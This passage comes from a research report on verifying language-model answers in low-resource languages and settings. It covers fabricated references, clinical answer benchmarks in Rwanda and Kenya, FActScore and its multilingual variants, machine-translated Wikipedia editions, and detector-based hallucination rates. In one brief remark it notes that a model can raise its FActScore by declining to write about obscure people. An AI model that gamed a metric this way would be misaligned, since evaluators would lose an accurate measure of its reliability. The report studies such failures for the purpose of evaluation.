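| Fabricated references | 4 of 68 (6%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Real references with no errors | 41 of 64 (64%) | 26 of 43 (60%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The narrower question produced more fabrications for binge eating disorder, where 46 per cent of references in the digital treatment review were fabricated, against 17 per cent in the overview. For body dysmorphic disorder it produced fewer, at 24 per cent against 32 per cent. Each topic had only one review, and references within a review are not independent, so some of these differences may come from a single bad answer. But the contrast between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously, at least for a model of that generation.

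The researchers could search databases, journal issues and publishers' websites for all three literatures, so the check was not much weaker for the less-studied topics, even though those had more errors. As in *El Gendi*, a genuine identifier did little to show that a reference was real. Of the 33 genuine identifiers attached to fabricated references, 21 led to real but unrelated articles. A reference to an unpublished hospital audit would be as hard to rule out as an unreported judgment.

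### Guidelines, and doctors who know them

A national guideline is a good reference corpus for questions about what it recommends. In Rwanda, community health workers, who have limited clinical training, follow a national decision algorithm for common conditions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a phone app that contains the algorithm and that 1,500 workers had by December 2024. If a model claims that the algorithm tells workers to give a certain drug, and the drug appears nowhere in the current version, the claim is false. Failing to find the drug in a search is nearly conclusive because the corpus is complete.

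The algorithm offers that certainty only for the cases it covers. Its fixed branches may handle unusual symptoms poorly, and those are the cases a health worker has most reason to ask a model about. The edition's date also matters, because an old edition left online can appear to support a dose that the ministry has since withdrawn.

Researchers have generally relied on experienced local doctors to judge advice that written guidelines don't cover. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers. Five models answered them, and so did local general practitioners and senior nurses. Six senior doctors then graded the answers to 506 questions on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

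In English, the two best models, Gemini 2 and GPT-4o, averaged 4.56 and 4.53. Gemini 2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. On the 105 questions asked in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, one model produced unusable text, while the other four lost an average of 0.15 points and still did better than the clinicians.

In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in Kenya. They gave five models and a group of local doctors 507 cases written by nurses. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Family physicians who did not know the source of each answer scored the doctors at 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with medical guidelines and the models at 4.25 to 4.72. The doctors did much better on how well their answers fitted regional,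 cultural and resource conditions, scoring 4.33, though the best model scored 4.86.

These scores are not error rates. Mwaniki and colleagues did not measure hallucinations, and a mark for agreement with guidelines is an expert's overall impression, so an answer with one wrong dose could still score well. The comparison may also favor the models. The doctors were advising a nurse whose basic competence they could assume, and wrote a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A short answer that leaves out what the nurse already knows can lose marks for omission. The graders also often disagreed, and their agreement ranged from no better than chance to moderate, depending on the criterion. All the Kenyan questions and answers were in English, the language of clinical training and national guidelines there, so the study doesn't show how the models would do in Swahili.

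Expert grading is also expensive. In Rwanda, an answer cost $5.43 from a general practitioner, $3.80 from a nurse and less than half a cent from a model. Grading cost $9.17 per assessment, about 2,000 times as much as a model's answer in Kinyarwanda. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, grading every answer at that price would cost about $138 million a year. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of the price, the bill would exceed $13 million.

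Models can do the grading for much less. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models grade the Rwandan answers. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents per assessment, which would lower the national cost to around $1.8 million. Its scores were also the closest to the doctors', but matched them on only four of the 11 criteria. Four of the five models moved further from the doctors' scores when grading in Kinyarwanda. The models' scores agreed with one another more than the doctors' did, but the models could still be making the same mistakes. None of the models found any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although some of the doctors did.

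### Mpox questions in Burmese

The language of an answer can make even a general finding hard to check. In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) asked four models 99 questions about mpox in Burmese, with web search turned off. A program compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it as agreeing, contradicting or neither. The hallucination rate, defined as the share of all answers labelled as contradictions, ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt.

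Vague answers lower that rate, because they count in the total but rarely contradict anything. SeaLLM, a small model built for Southeast Asian languages, had a rate of only 5 per cent with the simplest prompt. But 40 to 50 per cent of its answers were very generic, and one listed the people most at risk of mpox as "diseases, symptoms, and other disease contacts". If 5 of a model's 99 answers contradict the reference and another 45 are too vague to be useful, its error rate is 5 per cent of all answers but 9 per cent of the useful ones. SeaLLM also wrongly stated that children can't catch mpox. The reference answer warns that they may become more seriously ill than adults.

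The automatic labels were unreliable too. Trivedi and colleagues had people verify answers to 50 general knowledge questions in Armenian, which were not medical but went through the same kind of labelling. In one test, where the models received a paragraph containing the answer, the program marked 13 of the larger Llama model's 50 answers as contradictions. The annotators judged nine of those 13 to be true and found nine false answers that the program had not marked as contradictions. The reported contradiction rate of 26 per cent was therefore close to the real share of false answers, but mostly because the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

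Without the paragraph, the reported rate rose for all three models. For the Armenian model HyGPT, it rose from 24 to 56 per cent. That increase is probably real, because the annotators judged none of HyGPT's marked answers in this test to be true.

Human annotators also depend on the reference answer. In one example, they accepted Tallinn as the host of the 1980 Summer Olympics because it matched the reference, although Moscow hosted those games and Tallinn held only the sailing. In another, they marked a model wrong for correctly dating the Estonian Olympic committee to 8 December 1923, because the reference gave 1933. An annotator with access to other sources could have caught both mistakes. For a disputed figure on deaths in a country without registration, there may be no other source to consult.

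### How much medical knowledge is universal

Missing local records matter little for many medical claims, because human bodies work in much the same way everywhere. These include claims about how a disease spreads, what a drug does in the body and which symptoms signal an emergency. For example, a Burmese speaker who also reads English needs no record from Myanmar to check whether children catch mpox. The high scores in Rwanda and Kenya also suggest that general knowledge is enough to answer many of frontline workers' questions well.

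Choosing a treatment usually requires local facts too. Suppose a malaria test detects 95 per cent of infections and wrongly flags 5 per cent of uninfected patients wherever it is used. If 30 per cent of feverish patients in a district have malaria, a patient who tests positive has an 89 per cent chance of being infected. If only 1 per cent have it, the chance is 16 per cent. A model that describes the test perfectly can still give bad advice if it has the wrong local infection rate, and the checker needs local data to notice the error. Similarly, the general effects of antibiotics are well known, but their usefulness depends on local resistance. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that a correct treatment doesn't help in a rural clinic that doesn't have the drug.

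The objection fails entirely for claims about a population. Nobody can use knowledge of how strokes happen to work out how many Kenyans died of stroke last year.

The risk of an unchecked error also has to be weighed against the care people would get without a model. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, saw 9,691 patients with or without a model's suggestions in the medical record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure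 were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It was also too small to detect rare serious harms.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs from consultations where the model had raised a serious alert about the clinician's notes. The panel rated 92 per cent as safe or mostly safe and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the panel thought 716 of their decisions to follow or depart from it were unjustified. At least 634 of those decisions concerned advice the panel had rated safe or mostly safe. This suggests that the clinicians, the last check on the model, were setting aside much sound advice.

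The trial compared trained staff with and without a model, so it cannot show what happens where a patient or a barely trained worker uses one alone. In such a place, a model that is usually right about general findings may still be better than no advice, provided someone can recognise an emergency and refer the patient. A health ministry that wants its country's cancer death rate has more time. It can publish an estimate with a wide margin or pay for a survey, and it has little reason to accept a model's precise figure when no registry could confirm it.

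## Checking claims against sources in local languages

Registries and law reports don't cover many claims about people, places and events, so software often checks these claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia has editions in over 340 languages, but they differ greatly in size, and a method that works well with the English edition can fail with a smaller one.

### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a way of checking long answers that many later tools have copied. They asked models to write short biographies. A program first splits each biography into atomic facts, meaning single claims like the four in the Haringey passage. For each fact, the program retrieves relevant passages from the English Wikipedia. A language model then reads the passages and judges whether the statement is true. The score for a biography is

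FActScore = supported facts / all facts

so a biography with 24 supported facts out of 30 scores 80 per cent. A model's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write, which means it can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

In human checks, ChatGPT scored 58 per cent and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71 per cent. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and each cost about $4 to check. The best automatic version of the check came within two percentage points of the human score, though which version was best depended on the model being tested.

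The method assumes that the reference clearly either supports a fact or doesn't, that all facts matter equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. It measures whether a chosen source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true, so a fact that the source omits counts against the model. This happened even with the English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that seven could be marked unsupported only after someone read the whole page, often because the page did not mention the fact. One was a claim that an actor had given money to charity.

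### What goes wrong with a smaller edition

*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested each step in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, chosen as high-, medium- and low-resource languages. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro wrote the biographies, and two native speakers of each language checked them.

Errors began when sentences were split into individual facts. GPT-3.5 made about one error for every four Spanish sentences but more than one for every two Bengali sentences. In 19 cases it produced a Bengali "fact" that was not in the original sentence, which it never did in Spanish. The checker then counts an error against the biography for a statement it does not contain. GPT-4 made far fewer errors, though still more in Bengali than in Spanish. A small model trained for the task did no worse in Bengali than in the other two languages, so this step can be fixed.

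Kim and colleagues translated the English facts and passages into other languages so that the right passage always existed and they could test the search separately from coverage. The search program's top five results included the best passage 86 per cent of the time in English, 81 per cent in Arabic and 52 per cent in Bengali. Retrieving 20 passages instead of eight helped most in Bengali.

Kim and colleagues examined 180 cases where GPT-4, acting as judge, disagreed with the native speakers. In 100 of them, GPT-4 had ignored the supplied passages and given a verdict that was correct according to other sources. It was filling gaps in Wikipedia from memory, which improves the verdicts when the memory is right but means nobody has checked the facts against a record.

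Even a perfect fact-checker can't find support in an article that is missing or too short. Native speakers checked GPT-4's biographies of a sample of 32 people per language. In Bengali, they found support for 61 per cent of the facts using only the subject's Bengali Wikipedia page, and 97.5 per cent using the whole internet. In Spanish, the share rose only from 88 to 97 per cent.

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) linked this problem to article length in *Multi-FAct*. They translated Wikipedia articles from eight languages into English and used them to check biographies that people had already checked against the English edition. The shorter the article, the further the score was from the human score. Swahili articles about 100 people, some of the longest in that language, averaged 866 words, while the English articles about the same people averaged 5,003. Combining the articles from all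 eight languages almost eliminated the error, but this doesn't help when the only article in any language is short.

Newer tools solve parts of the problem. *OpenFActScore* (2025) runs the method on open models but keeps its three assumptions. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) built a reference from the Spanish and Danish Wikipedias. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, avoid the search by giving the model a Wikipedia article and asking questions whose answers are in it. A trained detector then marks the unsupported words. They published test data in 215 languages and detectors for 30, but report results only for English, German, Danish and Icelandic. They warn that the detector may flag too many true answers in lower-resource languages. The test also can't measure how often an article is missing, because it always supplies one.

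### Replacing Wikipedia with the web

Kim and colleagues then let Gemini Pro search Google instead of reading the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows their results for biographies that Gemini Pro wrote, using the same measures used for İlter's audit. It counts facts instead of references and treats the native speakers' verdicts, made using the whole internet, as correct.

| Language and reference | False facts flagged (sensitivity) | True facts flagged (false alarm rate) | Undetected error rate |
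|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Wikipedia | 82% | 27% | 3.0% |
| Spanish, web | 55% | 11% | 7.7% |
| Arabic, Wikipedia | 85% | 25% | 4.4% |
| Arabic, web | 63% | 12% | 11.5% |
| Bengali, Wikipedia | 97% | 47% | 0.6% |
| Bengali, web | 81% | 12% | 3.4% |

Using the web made the check more accurate overall, most of all in Bengali, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 61 to 87 per cent, but it also let more false facts through in every language. The Bengali Wikipedia check caught nearly every false fact because it rejected so many facts, including almost half of the true ones.

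Which reference is better therefore depends on what people do with the flags. If an editor deletes every flagged fact from 100 Bengali ones, checking against Wikipedia leaves about 44 facts, of which 1.4 per cent are false, while checking against the web leaves about 76, of which 4.5 per cent are false. A cautious editor might prefer the shorter, more accurate text. But only 31 per cent of the Wikipedia flags are right, compared with 60 per cent of the web flags, and an editor who sees that most flags are wrong may stop reading them. The comparison may also be biased towards the web, because the native speakers used the web to decide which facts were true.

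### When a machine wrote the reference

In an invented example, a model makes three claims in Twi, a Ghanaian language, about a local politician: that she was born in Kumasi, led a market traders' association in the 1990s and kept her council seat in 2012. The first is true, and her Twi Wikipedia article confirms it. The second is also true, but the only evidence is the association's handwritten minutes and a radio interview, so the checker marks it unsupported.

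The third is false, because she narrowly lost the seat. An English article reported this correctly, but a volunteer who doesn't speak Twi used a program to translate it into Twi. The program turned "narrowly lost" into "narrowly won", and the volunteer published the result. The model learned the error from that page, and the checker retrieves the same page and marks the claim as supported. The biography scores 67 per cent, which happens to be the true share of correct facts, although two of the three verdicts are wrong. Someone who deleted the unsupported fact would remove a true statement and keep the false one.

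A match between a model's answer and a reference article is evidence for the answer only if the article could have differed from it. If the two share an origin, they may match because they contain the same error. This can happen even if the model never used the article, because two programs trained on similar text can independently make the same translation error. Searching more pages doesn't help if other sites have copied the article.

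*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The article also reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it. People who did not speak the language had written virtually all of the articles. A later request to close the edition cited frequent nonsense from translation programs and AI tools, and only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades, for a language with roughly 60,000 speakers.

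These reports show that machine text is common, but not what share of its statements are false. A faithful translation of a correct article is a useful reference, even if nobody has corrected its grammar. Kim and colleagues found that unverified machine text can improve a check. They had GPT-4 write background notes on each fact and gave these to Gemini Pro along with the Wikipedia passages. In Bengali, the share of correct verdicts on Gemini Pro's biographies rose from 61 to 75 per cent, because most of the notes were true and Wikipedia covered so little.

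The same experiment gives limited evidence of a model confirming its own errors. When the check used GPT-4's notes as the reference for Gemini Pro's Spanish biographies, it accepted 33 per cent of the false facts, compared with 45 per cent when it used a web search. For GPT-4's own Spanish biographies, it accepted 79 per cent with the notes and 59 per cent with a web search. But false facts made up less than 3 per cent of what GPT-4 wrote, so the percentages for GPT-4 are based on few cases. In Arabic and Bengali, the check also accepted fewer of GPT-4's false facts with the notes than with a web search.

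A wrong reference can do more damage than an incomplete one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models from 2024 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, along with the fact-checkers' articles with the verdicts removed. Nearly all the English claims were false, and Llama 3.1 8B classified 80 per cent of them correctly when given the original articles. Deleting 40 per cent of the sentences most relevant to each claim lowered that score to 56 per cent, while altering details in the same share lowered it to 22 per cent. Larger models may detect some alterations using what they learned in training, but they have learned less about sparsely recorded facts.

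### Checking in English instead

Another option is to translate the claim into English and check it against the larger English reference. Shafayat and colleagues tested this with English biographies that people had already checked. They translated the biographies into eight other languages, then back into English for automatic checking. The automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 to 0.84, about as well as for untranslated English. This was a favourable test, since the biographies began in English and their subjects had English Wikipedia articles. The researchers used GPT-3.5 for translation because Google Translate did not keep a person's gender consistent through a text.

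Kim and colleagues found that the English edition was the better reference for Bengali even for local figures, though it worked less well for them than for international ones. For well-known local figures in Spanish and Arabic, the native editions were better. A checker could therefore choose the edition for each claim, using the Arabic one for an Arab celebrity, for example, and the English one for a little-known foreigner.

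Searching across languages without translating first works poorly. For *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), professional translators put 93 World Health Organization articles into ten African languages, because too few structured health documents existed in them. Every claim then had a matching document in all eleven languages, including English. The search programs often found the copy in the claim's language, but their scores fell by roughly 50 to 70 per cent when they also had to find the copies in other languages. An English page that settles a Hausa claim may therefore rank below irrelevant pages in Hausa.

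Translation can also lose details that a check depends on. A Bengali name can have several English spellings, and a search for one may miss pages that use another. A translator may render "district assembly" as "parliament", which turns a true claim about a councillor into a false one about a national politician. *SEEK* (2026) adds that mixing languages within a text makes its claims harder to match with evidence. Many local politicians have no English Wikipedia article, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, so a checker may find nothing to compare even a perfectly translated claim with.

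Some evidence has never been written down. Local radio reports and interviews with elders may be the best sources on a land dispute or a village election. Stanford HAI, an artificial intelligence institute at Stanford University, describes in a white paper how speech recognition can help transcribe a language once computers can display its script. A checker could then search transcripts of years of broadcasts. But the transcripts would also be machine-made, so the checker would need the recordings to verify a name or a number.

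### Models as judges in low-resource languages

Azime and colleagues also measured how well models judge a claim when the right document is in front of them. The model had to decide whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Native speakers had labelled the claims. GPT-5.2 had these scores when the prompt also pointed out the relevant sentences:

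| Claims | English | Average of ten African languages | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 83% | 79% | 74% (Wolof) |
| Culture and news | 98% | 82% | 71% (Swahili) |

The health claims were the same in every language, so their five-point gap is the better measure of the effect of language alone. The culture and news claims came from different articles in each language, and some sets may have been harder. That might explain why Swahili had the lowest score, although it has far more digital text than the other nine languages. On the African-language health claims, GPT-5.2 did better when the relevant sentences were not pointed out, averaging 83 per cent. Newer models may do better still.

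Many smaller open models scored close to chance, partly because they misinterpreted the task. One of them, AfriqueQwen-14B, rose from 34 to 77 per cent on the African-language health claims when given three worked examples. *ORBIT* (2026) also found near-random results when a small model had to judge evidence in Māori or Tigrinya. A free model run on a local computer may therefore check claims much less reliably than a leading laboratory's paid model.

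Translating claims into English helped Shah's small models. Llama's score rose from 25 to 64 per cent on the Greek claims and from 18 to 51 per cent on the Romanian ones. Shah's test had no true claims and counted only a verdict of "refuted" as correct, so these figures are closer to sensitivity than to overall accuracy. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. Translation can make stronger judges less accurate. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less accurate on Gemini Pro's biographies when they were translated into English from any of the three languages tested.

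Machine translation is also a doubtful way to train a program to judge claims. *FactNet* (2026) compared a program trained on claims in ten widely used languages with one trained on machine translations of those claims into the language being tested. In one test, the first program did better in all seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, although its training included no claims in any of them.

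Azime and colleagues tested searching and judging separately, but a real check needs both. If a search finds the right document for 60 of 100 claims and the model judges 80 per cent of those correctly, only 48 claims get a correct verdict based on the record. For the 40 claims whose document the search missed, the verdict depends on the model's memory or on how it treats a failed search.

### What human fact-checkers can cover

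A native speaker can avoid many of the errors in splitting, translation and judging. In *AfrIFact*, three native speakers of each African language labelled every culture and news claim, and their agreement ranged from substantial to almost perfect. But in Kim and colleagues' study, 37 per cent of the facts in GPT-4's biographies got different verdicts from native speakers limited to one Bengali Wikipedia page and native speakers using the internet.

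The larger limit is time. Min and colleagues paid their checkers $15 to $25 an hour, so the $4 they spent per biography covered about 10 to 16 minutes of work. At 15 minutes each, one person could check 28 biographies in a seven-hour day. That may be enough for a newsroom that checks a few widely shared claims, but not for every answer a chatbot gives in that language. The cost is one reason Kim and colleagues studied only three languages.

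Tools that would speed up the work mostly serve widely spoken languages. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes an annual research competition to build software for journalists and fact-checkers. Two of its three tasks in 2026 were multilingual, covering Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish. The organisers plan to add low-resource languages.

To check the claim about the politician in the Twi example, a local journalist could telephone the traders' association, ask who led it in the 1990s and request a photograph of the minutes. None of these programs can do that. The call might take less time than a careful web search, but unless she publishes what she learns, the next person to check the claim will have to call again.

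## Measured error rates across languages

Comparing error rates across languages requires checking thousands of answers in each one. Few languages have enough fact-checkers for that, so researchers rely on machine translation and automatic detectors. Their results conflict. When Thoresen and Smart asked five models questions about Wikipedia articles, an automatic detector flagged unsupported statements in 1 to 7 per cent of English answers, depending on the model, and in 18 to 60 per cent of Icelandic ones. But when ul Islam and colleagues estimated error rates in 30 languages, they found no correlation between a language's error rate and the amount of digital text in that language.

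The results conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Some measure how often a model makes errors, and others measure how well it spots planted errors. That second ability affects the sensitivity of a check only if the model does the checking.

### How the 30-language study worked

ul Islam and colleagues wanted to know how often models hallucinate in long answers to factual questions. They began with about 30,000 English training texts that contained deliberately inserted errors, each one marked. A translation program put these texts into 30 languages, and the researchers used them to train a detector based on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The detector reads a reference text from Wikipedia and then a model's answer, and marks each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that models read and write. Opinions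 and statements that the reference could not confirm also counted as hallucinations, so the resulting rates cover more than false statements.

The researchers then measured the detector's own mistakes. GPT-4 answered 300 questions in each language and inserted errors into its answers, which produced synthetic labels for about $77 per language. People also labelled the texts in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, for a total of $4,581. The other 25 languages have only the synthetic labels.

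These labels provide two figures for each language. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The estimate is

error rate = (precision × detections) / (recall × tokens)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens in some language and the detector flags 900. If the detector's precision is 80 per cent, 720 of those flags are right. If its recall is 60 per cent, those 720 are 60 per cent of the hallucinated tokens, so there are 1,200 in all and the error rate is 12 per cent. Without correcting for precision and recall, the rate would appear to be 9 per cent.

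GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions based on 25,685 articles from the 30 Wikipedia editions, and eleven open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters answered them. The detector was then used to estimate error rates in the answers, which averaged about 7 to 12 per cent of tokens, depending on the model. By language, the estimates ranged from 5.8 per cent for Sindhi, which is spoken in Pakistan and India and has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8 per cent for Hebrew. The rates did not correlate with the number of articles in a language's Wikipedia or with its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

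In November 2025, ul Islam and colleagues published a study of hallucination at EMNLP, a language technology conference. Its main finding, as stated in the abstract, is that the error rate "seems uncorrelated" with a language's digital footprint. Model size made more difference, with smaller models hallucinating significantly more than larger ones overall. Models whose developers listed more supported languages also hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88, but the study covered only six model families.

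### Why longer answers contain more errors

The models wrote longer answers in languages in which they were more proficient. The error rate is the share of tokens that are hallucinated, so at the same rate a longer answer contains more of them. At a rate of 8 per cent, an answer of 400 tokens contains 32 hallucinated tokens and an answer of 150 contains 12.

When they compared languages, ul Islam and colleagues found no sign that longer answers had more errors per token. The correlation between answer length and error rate was −0.05. The rate could have risen with length if models gave their most reliable details first and less reliable ones later.

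A reader of the longer answer still has more errors to find. If a fact-checker examines each claim separately, a longer answer takes more work to check, and at least one error is more likely to get through. A reader of the shorter answer learns less, though the study did not measure how much correct information the answers contained.

### How far to trust the Sindhi and Hebrew figures

Much of the difference between the Sindhi and Hebrew estimates comes from the correction for the detector's mistakes. On the synthetic labels, the Hebrew detector had a precision of 83 per cent but a recall of only 33 per cent, so the correction multiplies its detections by about 2.5. For Sindhi, precision was 82 per cent and recall 69 per cent, so the multiplier is about 1.2. Dividing the published rates by these multipliers suggests that the detector flagged roughly 6.7 per cent of Hebrew tokens and 4.9 per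 cent of Sindhi ones. If the detector actually caught 66 per cent of the Hebrew errors, the Hebrew estimate would fall to 8.4 per cent, which is ordinary for this study.

Hebrew's multiplier is unusual, though. Cantonese has a multiplier of about 1.6, and the other languages with published figures fall between roughly 1.0 and 1.3. The correction therefore casts more doubt on the top of the ranking than on the general lack of a pattern.

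To test whether synthetic labels give the right multiplier, ul Islam and colleagues estimated the rates for three models in the five human-labelled languages, once with synthetic labels and once with human labels. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, but this gives only limited support for the synthetic labels, because both sets use the same detections and differ only by a fixed factor for each language. For German, switching to human labels lowered the estimates by about a quarter.

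The human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4 either. The researchers accepted only annotators who had reached 40 per cent agreement with GPT-4's labels in a trial. Where five people labelled the same text, the researchers kept the labels of the person who agreed with GPT-4 most. All five languages are also widely used online. The main finding depends on languages like Sindhi, but nobody has checked the Sindhi multiplier against human labels.

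The choice of languages and articles also narrows the comparison. ul Islam and colleagues left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, among others, because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. They used only Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters that several people had edited, and excluded those tagged as unfinished or unverified. Their Sindhi questions therefore come from 519 of the better articles in Sindhi Wikipedia. The study would not detect a steep rise in errors that occurred only in languages with very little text, or on subjects without a decent article.

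Poor answers can also have low error rates. The researchers read 60 answers by one model in German and Arabic, and found that 10 per cent repeated words or sentences and 5 per cent amounted to "I don't know". Repeating a true sentence adds tokens but no errors, which lowers the rate. Small models may repeat themselves more in Sindhi than in German, but the researchers did not read a sample of Sindhi answers. The vague answers about mpox in Burmese also lowered SeaLLM's hallucination rate.

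### Icelandic, Indian languages and biographies

Other studies of models' own errors mostly found that models do worse in smaller languages. Thoresen and Smart asked five models 1,000 questions per language about articles they supplied. To train their detectors, they had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to include false dates, numbers and facts. The table shows the share of tokens the detector flagged and the share of answers with at least one flagged token, for the smallest and largest models.

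| | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, tokens | 3% | 9% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answers | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B, tokens | 2% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B, answers | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The larger model made far fewer errors, and the gap between the shares of flawed answers in English and Icelandic shrank from 53 percentage points to 16. The ratio between those shares fell less sharply, from about nine to one to about six to one.

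Unlike ul Islam and colleagues, Thoresen and Smart did not correct for the detector's mistakes. They published accuracy figures only for the Danish and German detectors, which both classified about 90 per cent of tokens correctly. Those two languages therefore make the fairer comparison, and every model did worse in Danish than in German. The Icelandic figures may include more false alarms, partly because Icelandic words tend to split into more tokens, each of which the detector could wrongly flag. The Icelandic figures also measure only faithfulness to the supplied article, not what models know about Iceland.

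*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge and skills in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The benchmark has 36,047 questions in nine categories, including general facts, facts about India, mathematics and putting events in order. One category contains questions with a false premise, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers). Gemini 2.5 Pro translated most of the questions from English, and bilingual reviewers checked about a tenth of the dataset. Fourteen open models, with 270 million to 120 billion parameters, answered 10,265 of the questions.

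The models did best in English, somewhat worse in Hindi and Gujarati, and worst in Marathi and Odia. On questions with a false premise or a similar flaw, the average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages, where 1 is perfect. Mistral-NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.58 overall in English and between 0.26 and 0.33 in the Indian languages. The largest models were more consistent across languages. Mathematics scores hardly varied by language, which suggests that the models could usually understand the questions.

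The scoring method had a large effect. When the instructions were in English, many models replied in the wrong language, usually English, in 22 to 47 per cent of cases. The strict score counts a correct English answer to an Odia question as wrong. On general questions about technology and the internet, the average strict score was 0.09. It rose to 0.51 when Terdalkar and colleagues compared each reply with the correct answer in the language the model had used and allowed small differences in wording. A low strict score is therefore not evidence of a false statement, though it still matters to someone who reads only Odia and can't use an English reply.

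In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) tested long answers, which makes their study the closest to ul Islam and colleagues' in that respect. They adapted FActScore to biographies that models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families wrote in 19 languages, and found that hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. Because they used Wikipedia as the reference, these gaps may partly reflect short or missing articles, as in Kim and colleagues' Bengali results.

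### How well models spot planted errors

Three further benchmarks test how well models check claims. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) used pages from the South African government's services portal, available in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared in both the English and the translated page, then changed a date, name, number or place in the same way in both languages. In one example, it changed the period for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years. Pairs of native speakers reviewed 500 statement pairs per language and agreed closely (an average kappa of 0.83).

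Four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then judged 3,500 statements per language, half of them false, without any reference text. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one figure out of 100.

| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 86 | 78 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| Aya-101 | 78 | 73 | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| T0++ | 76 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 59 |
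| Llama 3.1 | 72 | 59 | 55 | 53 | 51 |

The models' scores are lower than in English by an average of about 9 points in isiXhosa to 16 in Sepedi. A program that flagged every statement would score 67, more than T0++ and Llama 3.1 scored in most of the South African languages. The models mostly erred by accepting false statements. On average, they missed 22 per cent of the errors they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the true statements they had accepted in English. A person relying on such a checker in Sepedi would see few false alarms and might conclude that it was working well.

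Ralethe and Buys also gave the models relevant facts from a knowledge base. According to their abstract, this reduced the gap by 59.4 per cent on average, but the scores they publish by language imply a reduction of about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. They describe their retrieval as idealised, so a real search would probably help less, especially where no database contains the facts.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *Halluverse-M^3*. They machine-translated English answers and dialogue summaries into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and had native speakers discard bad translations. A language model then inserted one error into each text. The tested models were given the correct and altered versions side by side and had to classify the error as a wrong name, a wrong relationship or a wholly invented statement. Because the models had the correct version to compare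 against, the task tests the ability to classify errors more than the ability to find them.

GPT-4o scored highest, with 89 per cent on English answers and 81 per cent on Hindi ones. On summaries, it scored 80 per cent in English and 72 per cent in Hindi. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had also inserted the errors. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7 to 9 points lower in Hindi than in English. The Hindi labels may also be slightly less reliable, since native speakers agreed on them less often (a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.83 for English).

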